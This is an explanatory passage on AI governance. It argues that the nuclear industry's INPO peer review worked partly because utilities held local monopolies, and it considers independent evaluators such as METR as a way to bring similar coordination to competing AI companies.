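The absence of competition may have mattered most. American electricity companies mostly had local monopolies in the 1980s, so one that closed a reactor for repairs didn't lose its customers to a company in the next state. If the two companies in the example had such monopolies, one that rushed while the other was careful would have half of the market instead of 80%, so it would earn 35 by rushing and 40 by being careful. INPO's members therefore gave up little by taking care, and peer pressure had to overcome complacency more than a commercial race.

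Nuclear power companies could show one another their methods because sharing a better way to train reactor operators did not threaten the company that invented it. But a Google engineer who spent two weeks reviewing OpenAI's training runs would gain information worth billions of dollars. Competition law is another obstacle. Amodei describes some forms of coordination as "legally challenging" and wants government support for them.

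Independent evaluators could assess AI companies in place of rivals' engineers. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it could in principle judge several companies by the same standard without passing on their secrets. To copy INPO's annual meeting, the companies would also have to let METR bring their chief executives together and show each of them how the others had done.
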